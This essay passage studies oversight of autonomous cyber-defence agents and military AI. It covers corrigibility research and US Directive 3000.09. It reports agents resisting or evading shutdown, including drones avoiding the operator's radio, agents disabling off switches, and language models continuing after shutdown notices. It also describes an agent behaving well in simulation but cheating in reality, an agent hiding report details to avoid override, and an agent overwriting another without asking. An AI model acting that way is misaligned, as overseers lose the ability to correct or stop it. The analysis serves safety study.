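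Blue-17's block is fairly cautious. Because its identification of malware is uncertain, it diverts Red-35 into a honeypot, a decoy system where it can observe what the attacker does. If Red-35 were a legitimate program, somebody could presumably reconnect it, although the lost messages might already have harmed the mission.

Blue-17 treats Blue-23, a fellow agent, much more drastically. It destroys software on another device, which the main report forbids. The appendix probably differs because it comes from a separate journal article, but a programmer would have to decide which rule to follow. Blue-17 asked for instructions before it blocked the malware, but the timeline includes no such request before it overwrites Blue-23. The operator has five seconds to prevent the overwrite and gets no message that it is about to happen.

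The evidence is also weak, because an invalid signature means that Blue-17 can't tell who sent the message. Blue-23 may be infected, or Red-35 may have forged it in Blue-23's name. If Blue-17 always overwrites the apparent sender, an enemy could make it destroy healthy agents one after another without breaking into any of them. Ignoring the message would be safer until other evidence confirmed the infection.

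De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott recognise that an agent able to copy itself might spread too far, and they mention the Morris worm and Stuxnet. They suggest that several devices should approve a transfer first, and that an agent should delete itself if it detects that it is outside its intended network. Approval by several devices would also help against forged messages, unless the enemy controlled the devices that voted. But this approval requires communication, and Blue-17 had heard from only one neighbour in 28 seconds when it overwrote Blue-23.

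### Six stages of decision

The workshop report by Kott and colleagues offers a more orderly way to decide when an agent should ask for help. In their part of it, Benjamin Blakely and Paul Theron propose six stages, which Theron and colleagues later mention as options for AICA's planner:

1. **Offline machine learning:** before deployment, engineers condense past data into a small set of patterns.
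2. **Pattern recognition:** the agent compares what it senses with those patterns and acts on a confident match.
3. **Online machine learning:** if it has enough power and time, it also considers what happened after its earlier actions.
4. **Escalation to a human:** it offers the operator alternatives, or reports that it has found nothing acceptable.
5. **Game-theoretic search:** it looks a few moves ahead and chooses an action that is likely enough to achieve the desired result.
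6. **Fail-safe:** it does whatever its designers loaded for this situation before the mission.

A review step, which Blakely and Theron call an arbiter, checks each proposal before the agent acts. If a stage can't run or produces no acceptable decision, the agent goes on to the next. It therefore skips the human and keeps operating when there is not enough time or no link, such as when the radio is jammed. In Blue-17's case, it would go straight from machine learning to the game-theoretic search.

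This order saves the operator's attention because easy cases never reach them, but confident mistakes don't reach them either. If the pattern stage settles 900 of 1,000 alerts and is right 99 percent of the time, it makes nine wrong decisions, and the operator has no chance to stop any that the arbiter misses. The agent refers a decision to a human only when it is uncertain, regardless of how much damage the action could do. A severity rule could fill this gap by having the arbiter block any action that might disable a weapon or the brakes until a person approved it, even if the agent were certain. If the agent had no link to an operator, it would need a less harmful alternative.

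Blakely and Theron leave the choice of fail-safe open because no single action suits every mission. They ask whether the agent should do nothing, return home, terminate, destroy itself or act with less confidence than usual. The last option is hardly a fail-safe, since it would make the agent more likely to act just after five stages had failed to find an acceptable action. It might be justified if the malware were about to fire a weapon, but then the designers should choose the emergency action in advance instead of lowering the confidence required for every action.

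### A reward for calling for help

An agent that learns when to call for help needs some measure of a good call. Guarino, Komárková and Rowell provide one in a deliberately simple example, AGENTX, which Kott and colleagues reprint. AGENTX manages honeypots among the servers of a cloud service. It can start decoy servers, plant dummy files, quarantine files and send a "cry for help" to other agents or humans. Its reward is

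R = *a* × (attacks on decoys ÷ attacks on real servers) + *b* × (resources freed ÷ total resources) + *c* × (justified calls ÷ false calls)

where *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each part. Resources freed are negative when an action uses resources up.

If the agent makes nine justified calls and one false call, the last ratio is 9. With three false calls, it falls to 3. With none, the agent's record is perfect, but the ratio is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Adding one to the number of false calls could fix this. The agent would then score 9 with no false calls and 4.5 with one.

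The larger problem concerns doubtful cases. Let *J* be the number of justified calls so far, *W* the number of false ones (at least one), and *p* the probability that the present attack is real. A justified call raises the original ratio by 1/*W*, and a false one lowers it by *J*/(*W*(*W* + 1)). If the agent considers only this ratio and its next call, calling pays when

*p* > *J* ÷ (*J* + *W* + 1)

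After nine justified calls and one false one, the agent should call only if it is more than 82 percent sure that the call is justified. After 99 justified calls and one false one, the threshold rises to 98 percent. The formula therefore discourages the agent from calling when in doubt, and the threshold rises as its record improves. An agent that has never made a justified call gains from calling about almost anything.

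Missed attacks don't appear in this ratio. They may affect the reward indirectly, since an intruder left alone could attack more real servers and lower the part weighted by *a*. The size of this effect depends on the weights, which the designers would tune beforehand or during early training.

False calls still do harm, as the earlier example of an operator with 140 requests showed. A better rule would weigh that harm against the harm from missed attacks, like the earlier rule for when a Patriot battery should fire by default. If a missed attack does nine times as much harm as a false call, the agent should call whenever it estimates more than a 10 percent chance that the attack is real.

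Engineers could measure both unjustified calls and missed attacks in the trial that Guarino, Komárková and Rowell propose. The testers would generate all the legitimate traffic themselves, so they could assume that everything else came from attackers. Measuring these errors would be much harder in the field, where somebody has to investigate whether each call was justified and nobody may ever discover a missed attack. Under radio silence, the agent may not even learn whether its call arrived. De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott warn against letting an agent learn that requests to the command node are usually fruitless and not worth making. Blue-17's experience would support that conclusion, so designers should exclude failures caused by the link when training the agent to decide whether to ask.

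### When every agent has the same reflex

A rule that works well for one agent may fail when thousands follow it together. For example, in the workshop report by Kott and colleagues, Blowers, Harney and Wehner describe network gateways that all slow down at once when an emergency produces a burst of traffic.

Suppose 20 gateways on separate routes can each pass 100 messages a second, or 2,000 in all. An attack raises demand to 1,500 messages a second. If every gateway halves its rate, the network can pass only 1,000, and the queue grows by 500 messages every second. No gateway is faulty, so inspecting them individually would not reveal the problem.

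Blowers, Harney and Wehner suggest varying the gateways' logic. They note that people judge the same event differently, which protects groups from some shared failures. If half the gateways in the example followed another rule and stayed at full speed, the network could pass all 1,500 messages. But this works only when messages can take separate routes. If a message has to pass through five gateways in a row, and each has an even chance of slowing down, the chance that none does is 1 in 32.

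Varying the rules also makes supervision harder. Under the NATO model, operators are supposed to know every reflex in advance, which is easier with one rule than with twenty. It may be better to keep one rule and limit its combined effect, for example by reserving part of each gateway's capacity for urgent messages from authenticated senders. This needs no coordination during the attack, though it assumes the enemy can't forge those messages.

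A fleet of vehicles with identical copies of AICA would have the same weakness. If a legitimate software update looked like malware, every copy might quarantine it within seconds. Confining destructive actions to the agent's own computer wouldn't prevent this, because each agent would damage only its own. Blowers, Harney and Wehner want engineers to test single devices, then groups, and finally groups in a realistic copy of the network where they will work. Installing each update on a few vehicles first would also be sensible.

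### Hiding from malware and answering to people

AICA has to stay hidden because malware may look for it and destroy it. Kott calls self-defence and self-preservation a key responsibility of the agent. He also wants operators to monitor and control it as far as the communication channels permit. These aims conflict because malware on the same computer may notice the messages that supervision requires.

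Checking for orders can reveal the agent to malware, because a program usually has to make a request to the operating system to read a sensor or a network connection, and the malware may intercept that request. Kott and colleagues therefore recommend that an agent that needs to stay hidden sense only on demand, but they acknowledge that this could cut it off from outside orders. An operator could then send an urgent stop order over a working radio while the agent wasn't checking for orders.

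As safeguards, the designers require AICA to let a controller observe, direct and modify it, and to supply data the controller can use to judge whether it is trustworthy. It must not deceive operators or friendly agents. They also suggest hidden channels for its messages, and De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott would run the agent outside the operating system it protects, where malware can't detect it. The agent is meant to preserve itself, but it may destroy itself to avoid harming its own side.

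Several of these sensible requirements depend on conditions that an attack removes. The controller can direct the agent only when circumstances permit. A hidden channel still fails if the enemy jams the radio. A hardware security chip can check the agent's software at startup but cannot detect whether malware has altered it since, so a corrupted agent could keep reporting that nothing is wrong. The group lists how and why to overrule an agent's goals among its open research questions.

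Checking for orders at secret, prearranged times would be a reasonable compromise. If the agent checked every ten minutes and the link was working, an order arriving at a random moment would wait five minutes on average and ten at most, so the operator would know the longest possible delay. That is far too slow to stop Blue-17, but fast enough to end a mistaken quarantine before the vehicle leaves its base.

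The group also answers critics of "good viruses", defensive programs that spread by themselves. The designers argue that AICA is different because it copies itself only under explicit conditions and only between authorised, cooperating computers. The distinction holds as long as the software enforces those conditions correctly, which the engineers would have to show by testing.

### What exists, and how much authority it has

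In 2019 the group's own examples were at an early stage. Kott and colleagues describe AHEAD, a system that runs decoy services alongside real ones and adapts them to the attacker. The decoys existed as prototypes, but the controller that would decide how to change them was still in development. AHEAD was also a single agent that could not negotiate with others.

Another project, the Autonomous Malware-centric Deception System, produced a working prototype. Its developers monitored about 130 software functions that malware uses to reach files, networks and system settings, to learn what information it looks for. The prototype recognised known malware by its digital fingerprint. The planner had one playbook, which planted false passwords for a file-transfer program and set up a decoy server where the intruder could use them. The prototype shows that software can link detection, planning and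 action, but one playbook for known malware is far from AICA's aim of defeating an enemy that adapts. The description of the prototype gives no success rate.

The group expected a full programme to take eight or nine years. Work on planning and execution would take about two years and end with a comparison between the agent's repair plans and those of experienced human defenders. Work on learning would take another three years, and work on cooperation, stealth and interaction with people three or four more. A programme that began in late 2019 and kept to this schedule would still be in its last phase in 2026. In 2023, Kott wrote that most defensive tools were still "watchers". They could block suspicious traffic and quarantine files, but people had to plan the response and handle the recovery.

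By 2026 companies had begun to hand over more. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, report that security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, were starting to delegate detection, the sorting of alerts and containment to autonomous agents. Fully unattended defence was not yet ordinary practice. They propose sorting the agent's authority into four states:

| State | What the agent may do | Part played by people |
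|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose an action | A person approves it |
| Reversible | Act, if it can undo the result within a set time | A person can override or reverse it |
| High-impact | Take serious actions authorised in advance | A person must review them afterwards |
| Halt | Almost nothing | An operator can impose this state through at least two independent channels |

In one example of a company's rules, an agent may isolate a test computer but needs approval from two people to isolate a system that serves customers. The agent may not revoke every user's credentials at once. The limits can also vary with the time and the sensitivity of the data. The limit on isolation resembles AICA's rule about its own host, but it depends on the computer's importance instead of its location.

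Kang and colleagues also want organisations to use drills and records of past responses to estimate the probability that a qualified person will override an action in time. If operators stopped the agent within the limit in 92 of 100 drills, the estimate would be 92 percent. This is much more informative than a written promise of human oversight in a manual. But a drill with one alarm could give a misleading result if a real attack would set off fifty.

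The paper tests the framework on two invented cases, so the results show how an audit would work but do not measure how well agents perform. In one case, an agent sees a server renaming many files as part of an approved migration, mistakes this for ransomware and disconnects the server, which interrupts a service for customers. The audit finds that a person could have intervened in time and that the action was reversible, but that nobody had told the agent about the migration. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also lacked outside information, but could not undo its action.

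An operator has more time to veto a reversible action, because the deadline *T* in the veto formula is the moment when an action can no longer be undone. Blue-17 could release a program from its honeypot an hour later, but overwriting Blue-23 might erase the only evidence that it had been healthy. On a jammed vehicle, the probability of a timely human override is close to zero, so the agent would fail the test that Kang and colleagues set for high-impact actions. Its designers could restrict it to reversible actions until the link returned, but malware that a quarantine could not stop would be able to do damage until then.

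## Whether a learning agent will accept being overridden

Limiting an agent to reversible actions helps only if the agent lets somebody reverse them. The four tiers describe whether a stop order can reach an agent in time, and are based on the assumption that the agent does nothing to avoid the order or weaken its effect. This assumption is safe for Auto GCAS, whose program stays the same however often pilots cancel a recovery. It is less safe for a learning agent, which adjusts its behaviour according to results, because an override changes those results.

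In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards actions that bring more reward over time. Suppose a patrol drone earns reward for each vehicle it finds, and its operator often calls it back from one valley. Because those flights end early and earn little, the drone may learn to avoid the valley, or to fly behind a ridge where the operator's radio can't reach it. The reward alone can produce this behaviour, even if nobody programmed the drone to resist orders and it has no fear of being switched off. An agent like AICA, which has to preserve itself against malware, would need particular care.

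Researchers call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it or turn it off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four requirements that Nate Soares and colleagues set in 2015. The agent should tolerate or assist attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also tend to repair safety measures that break, and preserve people's ability to correct it as it changes. A drone that obeys every stop order but never reports that its receiver is failing would meet only some of these requirements.

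### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In the model, a robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to her.

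Suppose that a drone could jam a radio transmitter. With probability 0.6 the transmitter is the enemy's, and jamming it is worth 10 points. With probability 0.4 it belongs to a friendly unit, and jamming it costs 20. The expected results are

act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

switch off: 0

let a perfect operator decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is the best option because the operator allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that if the human always chooses what is better for her, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or harm her.

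The proof depends on treating the human's decision as information about the action. If the off switch worked at random, the robot would learn nothing about the action from being switched off. If such a switch fired half the time, waiting would be worth −1 in this example, which is worse than the robot switching itself off.

### Operator errors and lost links

Real operators make mistakes, as the Patriot crews did. If the operator wrongly blocks a good action or wrongly allows a bad one with probability *e*, deferring is worth

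0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 20 = 6 − 14*e*

This beats switching off only when *e* is below about 0.43. An operator who is wrong one time in ten still brings the value to 4.6, so supervision doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Applying the same reasoning to a military agent is uncomfortable, because the agent's own estimate of the operator's competence would decide whether it obeys.

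The link can fail too. Suppose the operator is perfect but messages get through only with probability *p*. The result then depends on the default action:

stop by default: 6*p*

act by default: 6*p* − 2 × (1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 2

| Probability that the link works | Stop by default | Act by default |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 |

For a semi-autonomous subroutine, the second tier, stopping is the better default here whenever the link might fail. If the default were to go ahead and the link worked less than a quarter of the time, the drone would do better to switch itself off than to ask. A reflex, the first tier, corresponds to the bottom row because no order can arrive before it finishes. The value in that row is −2, so jamming this transmitter should not be a reflex.

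The answer changes when identification is better. If the transmitter is the enemy's with probability 0.9, acting at once is worth 7, and consulting a perfect operator first raises the value to 9. Acting by default is then worth 7 + 2*p*, which is never worse than acting without asking. Stopping by default is worth 9*p*, so a drone under that rule would gain by bypassing the operator if the link worked less than about 78 percent of the time.

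A rule requiring human approval for every attack gives a drone with an unreliable link a reason to get around the rule, even if the drone values every outcome exactly as its operator does. Designers who want the rule for legal or moral reasons therefore have to enforce it by some means other than the drone's own calculation.

### Why a certain agent gains nothing by asking

If the drone is certain that the transmitter is the enemy's, acting is worth 10. Deferring to a perfect operator is also worth 10, and deferring to one who makes mistakes is worth 10 × (1 − *e*). If the drone is certain that the transmitter is friendly, it will stop without being told. In both cases, by the drone's own estimate, the operator's answer cannot improve the result and may make it worse.

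Near-certainty has almost the same effect. If a drone puts the probability at 0.99, its expected payoff is 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1*e* from deferring, so deferring is better only if the operator errs less than about 2 percent of the time. If the true probability is 0.6, the drone has almost no incentive to seek the correction it badly needs.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend that an agent's uncertainty match what it actually knows. They find that exaggerating this uncertainty strengthens the agent's incentive to wait but makes it less useful, and that the loss grows when the agent has more actions to choose from.

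*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) extends the worry to agents with good goals. An agent that treats its goal and its own competence as settled counts a possible override purely as a loss, even if the goal is human welfare. It could make an override less likely without hurting anyone, for example by omitting details from its reports that usually make operators intervene. Clark accepts that the incentive reverses for an agent that is truly uncertain of its goal, and that an incentive to avoid override doesn't predict how a real system will behave. The argument still gives designers a reason to check what an agent reports as well as whether it stops.

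### Faulty goals and private information

The off-switch game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which an agent learns a human's goals from her behaviour. The game assumes that the agent's uncertainty covers whatever it might be wrong about. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error breaks this assumption. In its example, the agent has a 10 percent chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error makes the agent ignore a shutdown order and cause a loss of 50 points. These cases alone lose the human 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points on average, more than the 2 points she can gain at best.

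Carey then has the programmers hard-code the agent to shut down when told. The human now gets 1 point when the agent works properly and can shut it down for 0 points when it doesn't, for an average of 0.9. But this protection fails if the faulty agent can avoid the situations in which the order would reach it. Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't help, since it may then shut down when nothing is wrong. Giving it exactly the reward it would otherwise have earned is fragile, because even a tiny advantage from avoiding the button is enough to make the agent avoid it.

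He concludes that safety should rest on something like one small, verified module rather than on a whole set of correct beliefs and goals. This resembles the Simplex design, where a simple monitor can overrule a controller that nobody has fully verified. For a drone, the module should control the engine or the weapon directly.

A separate difficulty arises when the human and the agent know different things. In a game by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a program helps someone delete files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the program knows whether the deletion code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

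| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the program always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. If the program instead runs old code at once and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, because they also gain the 3 points for running old code on version 1.0. So an agent that shares the goals of the perfectly rational human it works with may still do best by sometimes acting without permission.

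More information doesn't reliably fix this. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which a better-informed human, or an agent able to send one more message, leads to less deference. If the agent can send everything it has observed, there is always a best strategy in which it defers every time. An agent under emissions control (EMCON) can't send that much. Commanders could still require it to ask, and accept the resulting loss of 0.75 points in this example. That loss seems reasonable for a weapon, though perhaps not for an agent that deletes malware.

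Both versions of the game also assume that asking the operator has no drawbacks, whereas a transmission takes time and may reveal the drone's position. In the example with 90 percent identification, asking a perfect operator adds 2 points, so the drone would act without asking if the delay and risk subtracted more than that. In the original game, the human is the agent's only source of information about the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with another source might disable the switch, find out more and decide for itself.

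Some replies make corrigibility depend less on uncertainty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes a strict ranking of goals and proves that it guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game. In such a ranking, no gain in a lower goal can make up for a loss in a higher one, much as the designers of Auto GCAS ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions. The agent then has no incentive to sacrifice the off switch for a better result, but an error in the code that implements the ranking could bring back Carey's problem.

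### Safe interruptibility

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about whether to obey, but many learning agents simply repeat what has earned reward, so being interrupted can change what they learn to do. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The human wants the robot to keep going out on dry days, but the interruptions make staying indoors look more rewarding.

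Safe interruptibility requires a robot to learn to behave as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong pursue this partly by treating an interruption as a temporary, externally imposed change in the robot's behaviour rather than as an event in its surroundings. Whether the robot then learns to behave as required depends on how it updates its estimates.

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods. Both keep an estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and revise it after every step. They differ in how they value what comes next:

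Q-learning: reward now + *γ* × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward now + *γ* × value of the next action actually taken

where *γ* is a number below one that discounts later rewards. Take *γ* = 0.9 and suppose the robot does one job and then stops. Walking outside earns nothing immediately. Under Q-learning, its value is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because the best next action is to carry a box, whether or not the human lets the robot do it. Under Sarsa, half the next actions are forced shutdowns worth nothing, so the value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot goes out and the Sarsa robot stays in.

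Orseau and Armstrong prove that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. After an interruption, the modified version uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, its usual way of choosing actions, instead of the action the human forced on the robot.

### What the agent must ignore

The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite world where the agent can try every action in every situation again and again. An operator who always stopped the agent in the same place would prevent this. The probability that a press of the button takes effect therefore has to start below one and rise towards it as the agent learns. One permitted schedule is

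probability that the agent obeys = 1 − *c* ÷ √*n*

where *n* is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and *c* is a constant no greater than one. If *c* is one, the agent obeys 90 percent of the time after 100 visits and 99 percent after 10,000. This is acceptable in a simulator, but not in an armed drone that is still learning in flight. A smaller *c* makes the agent more obedient from the start but slows its exploration.

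Ignoring interruptions can also make an agent ignore damage. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four learning methods in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent could disable its off switch before a supervisor used it. In another, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and a repaired form of Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Standard Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which keeps the variations in behaviour that earn the most reward, avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

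A supervisor's command and a damaged motor look alike to a learning agent, since both make the executed action differ from the chosen one. A drone trained to ignore the possibility of being overridden might therefore also ignore the risk of a jammed rudder. Langlois and Everitt suggest recording damage as a change in the surroundings and an override as a change in the action. The agent can then learn to avoid damage while ignoring the possibility of being overridden, provided that the designers can tell the two apart in advance.

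In another experiment, a supervisor simulated the agent and blocked it in reality if it cheated in the simulation. The evolution strategy learned to behave well in the simulation and cheat in reality. Q-learning tried to cheat in both and the supervisor kept catching it, so it received less reward, but its cheating was easy to detect. An armed force that certifies agents mainly in simulators would have good reason to prefer Q-learning's kind of failure.

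Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible, including methods that adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of actions. They also note that a scheduled interruption may need a different solution. A drone that will lose contact with its operator when radio silence begins at 02:00 should finish or suspend its task beforehand, but an agent that acts as though interruptions never happen won't prepare for one.

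A safely interruptible agent also learns nothing from being stopped. If an operator calls a Q-learning drone back from the same target ten times, the drone doesn't infer that the target may be friendly, whereas the robot in the off-switch game would. Safe interruptibility therefore suits an agent whose reward already describes the task correctly, as Orseau and Armstrong assume it does. Where the reward may be wrong, the drone's supervisors have to notice the repeated overrides and correct the reward.

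### Language models and the cost of compliance

Thorstad reviews tests from 2025 and 2026 in which some language models kept working on a task after being told they were about to be shut down. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown greatly reduced this behaviour and in some tests eliminated it. Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when the stakes were catastrophic, partly because the main study used one harmless task. None of the tests he describes involved a military agent. Wording still matters for an operator on a poor link, because a one-word stop order may leave out the explanation that made some models comply.

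He also objects to the side effects of some remedies. One method trains an agent to have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, so that it gains nothing by delaying shutdown. In a grid world where pressing a button gives the agent more time to collect coins, it presses the button only some of the time, no matter how many coins it misses. A reconnaissance drone with the same training might not save fuel for a longer search.

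## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons and the UN talks

An armed force can refuse to buy a weapon that its operators can't control, so it doesn't have to trust that the weapon will learn to accept an override. In the United States, the main policy for such decisions is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. (The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War.) Many other governments want binding international rules, which diplomats have discussed at the United Nations for more than ten years.

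### How the directive classifies weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer towards the target. But the weapon's designers must intend it to attack only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

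The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, after somebody switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised weapons, which let an operator stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage, also fall into this class. A weapon that only gives the operator a veto is therefore autonomous, so Patriot is semi-autonomous when it needs an operator's approval to fire and autonomous in automatic mode.

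A single NATO tier can include systems from more than one of these categories because the tiers concern messages and defaults, whatever the action. An armed drone that flies home by default after losing its link can still be semi-autonomous, but one that by default searches for another target is autonomous.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Department of Defense requires designers of both kinds of weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions about force, but the directive doesn't define "appropriate". The US government has said the word's meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

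*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out that there is no requirement for a human in the loop, although Pentagon officials and outside experts often cite one. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon. This flexibility suits a ship's gun that has five seconds to stop a missile, but it gives engineers no figure for how much time an operator needs.

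The directive also requires a weapon to complete an attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from an operator. Its controls must show which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will take by itself. Patriot's tactical director seems to have lacked that information in 2003, when an order to ready the launchers caused one to fire.

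### Senior review and its exceptions

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

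Before development, reviewers check that the design accounts for risks to anything that isn't a target. Before the weapon enters service, they check that tests have covered realistic enemy action and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it doesn't work as intended. Lawyers review it at both stages. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially, which could happen often with software that learns.

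Four kinds of weapon don't need this senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles or occupied sites against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, and select only equipment as targets
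- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, describes the waiver as in effect an escape clause from the whole approval process.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how strict the review is. According to a 2019 congressional report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it. Human Rights Watch also cites a Pentagon official who declined in January 2023 to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps nobody had submitted a weapon for review, or the Pentagon had kept the reviews private. Congress has since required yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

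### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon's announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), described the core of the directive as unchanged. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version clarified the process without adding major limits. However, some details became stricter and others looser.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle must not choose new targets | No separate rule |
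| Limits on an attack | Time | Time and area |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a type of tank |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Crewed vehicles and sites, with the weapon located there | Also weapons elsewhere on a network, and defence of uncrewed vehicles |
| Purpose of testing | To "ensure" that the weapon works as intended | To give "sufficient confidence" that it does |
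| Request for a waiver | All three reviewers ask, and the legal review stays | Any one of four officials may ask |

Scharre considers the definition of a target group the most significant clarification. He also points out that the old rule on defensive weapons kept people close enough to shut down a faulty weapon by hand. Under the new rule, an operator may have only a radio link to a weapon elsewhere on a network.

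The 2023 version no longer expressly rules out waiving the legal review. But it separately requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews, and the waiver power doesn't appear to cover that requirement.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) explicitly required designers to make sure that, if communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not select and attack targets that no authorized operator had chosen. The 2023 version has no such rule. Scharre's commentary doesn't mention this change, but it is the most important one for weapons that may lose contact with their operators.

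The change may matter less than it seems. If engineers design a drone to choose new targets after it loses its link, the drone has an autonomous mode and normally needs senior review, as it did before. The limits on time and area also help, because a drone that can't complete its attack within them and can't reach its operator has to end the attack.

But the old rule made designers plan for this particular failure, whereas the current definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what they intend. If a drone loses sight of the lorry its pilot chose and attacks a similar one, the designers should have prevented this under the old rule, but they could now argue that the drone was still semi-autonomous because they never intended it to choose a target. Neither version stops an autonomous weapon that has passed review from selecting targets without a link.

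### Where the earlier cases fall

The directive binds only the US Department of Defense, so it doesn't apply to other countries' weapons, such as Ukraine's drones. The table shows which of the directive's categories would probably cover such weapons if US forces used them.

| Case | Probable category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| A ship's gun that fires at missiles automatically | Operator-supervised | No |
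| A drone finishing an attack on a vehicle its pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Networked bombs with a list of particular launchers | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Networked bombs that may attack any launcher of one type | Autonomous | Yes |
| A wingman attacking a radar that the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A wingman choosing which air defences to attack | Autonomous | Yes |
| A drone that selects transmitters and jams them | Autonomous but non-lethal | No |
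| A cyber-defence agent | Outside the directive | No |

The gun qualifies for its exception only if the crew can end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. A purely reflexive weapon with no stop command would fail that test and need senior review. A ship's gun has a stop command, but its crew could probably use it only in time to prevent an attack on the second target, not the first. The directive sets no minimum time for a veto, so the Pentagon could accept one that comes too late to stop the first shot.

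The restriction to equipment also protects people less than it appears to. Scharre counts aircraft as equipment for this purpose, and the Tornado that a Patriot system shot down in 2003 had two people in it.

A drone with terminal guidance remains semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the target. The directive may not cover a drone that the pilot steers by cable all the way to the target, since it excludes munitions that an operator guides manually.

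A list of particular launchers meets the directive's definition of a target group, but a type of launcher doesn't, which resolves a question that Golden Horde left open. The directive is less clear about groups that change. If four of the tanks in an approved formation drive off and join another, it doesn't settle whether the bombs may follow them.

Some missiles look for their target only after launch. They can still count as semi-autonomous if their crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen target. How likely that is depends on the surroundings. Suppose that a seeker searches a circle with a radius of five kilometres, which covers about 79 square kilometres. If other ships are scattered at random, then

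chance that no other ship is inside = *e*^(−ships per square kilometre × 79)

The chance is about 92 percent with one other ship per 1,000 square kilometres and about 45 percent with one per 100. The missile and its software are the same in both seas, and the directive gives no figure below which the missile would become autonomous.

The directive partly covers delegation between machines, because it defines an operator as a person. If one uncrewed wingman selects a radar and sends a second the command to attack it, no operator has selected the target, so the second aircraft is acting as an autonomous weapon. But the directive doesn't require machines to report such handovers to the pilot. Reviewers might also approve each aircraft separately without considering what the two could do together.

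The directive makes an unusually broad exception for jammers, which need neither senior review nor an operator who can stop them. This seems reasonable for jamming an enemy radar, but a jammer that blocks a friendly unit's radio during an attack could get people killed.

The directive excludes cyber capabilities. An agent like AICA could therefore stop an armed vehicle's engine without counting as an autonomous weapon, although reviewers might examine it when they check the vehicle's cybersecurity.

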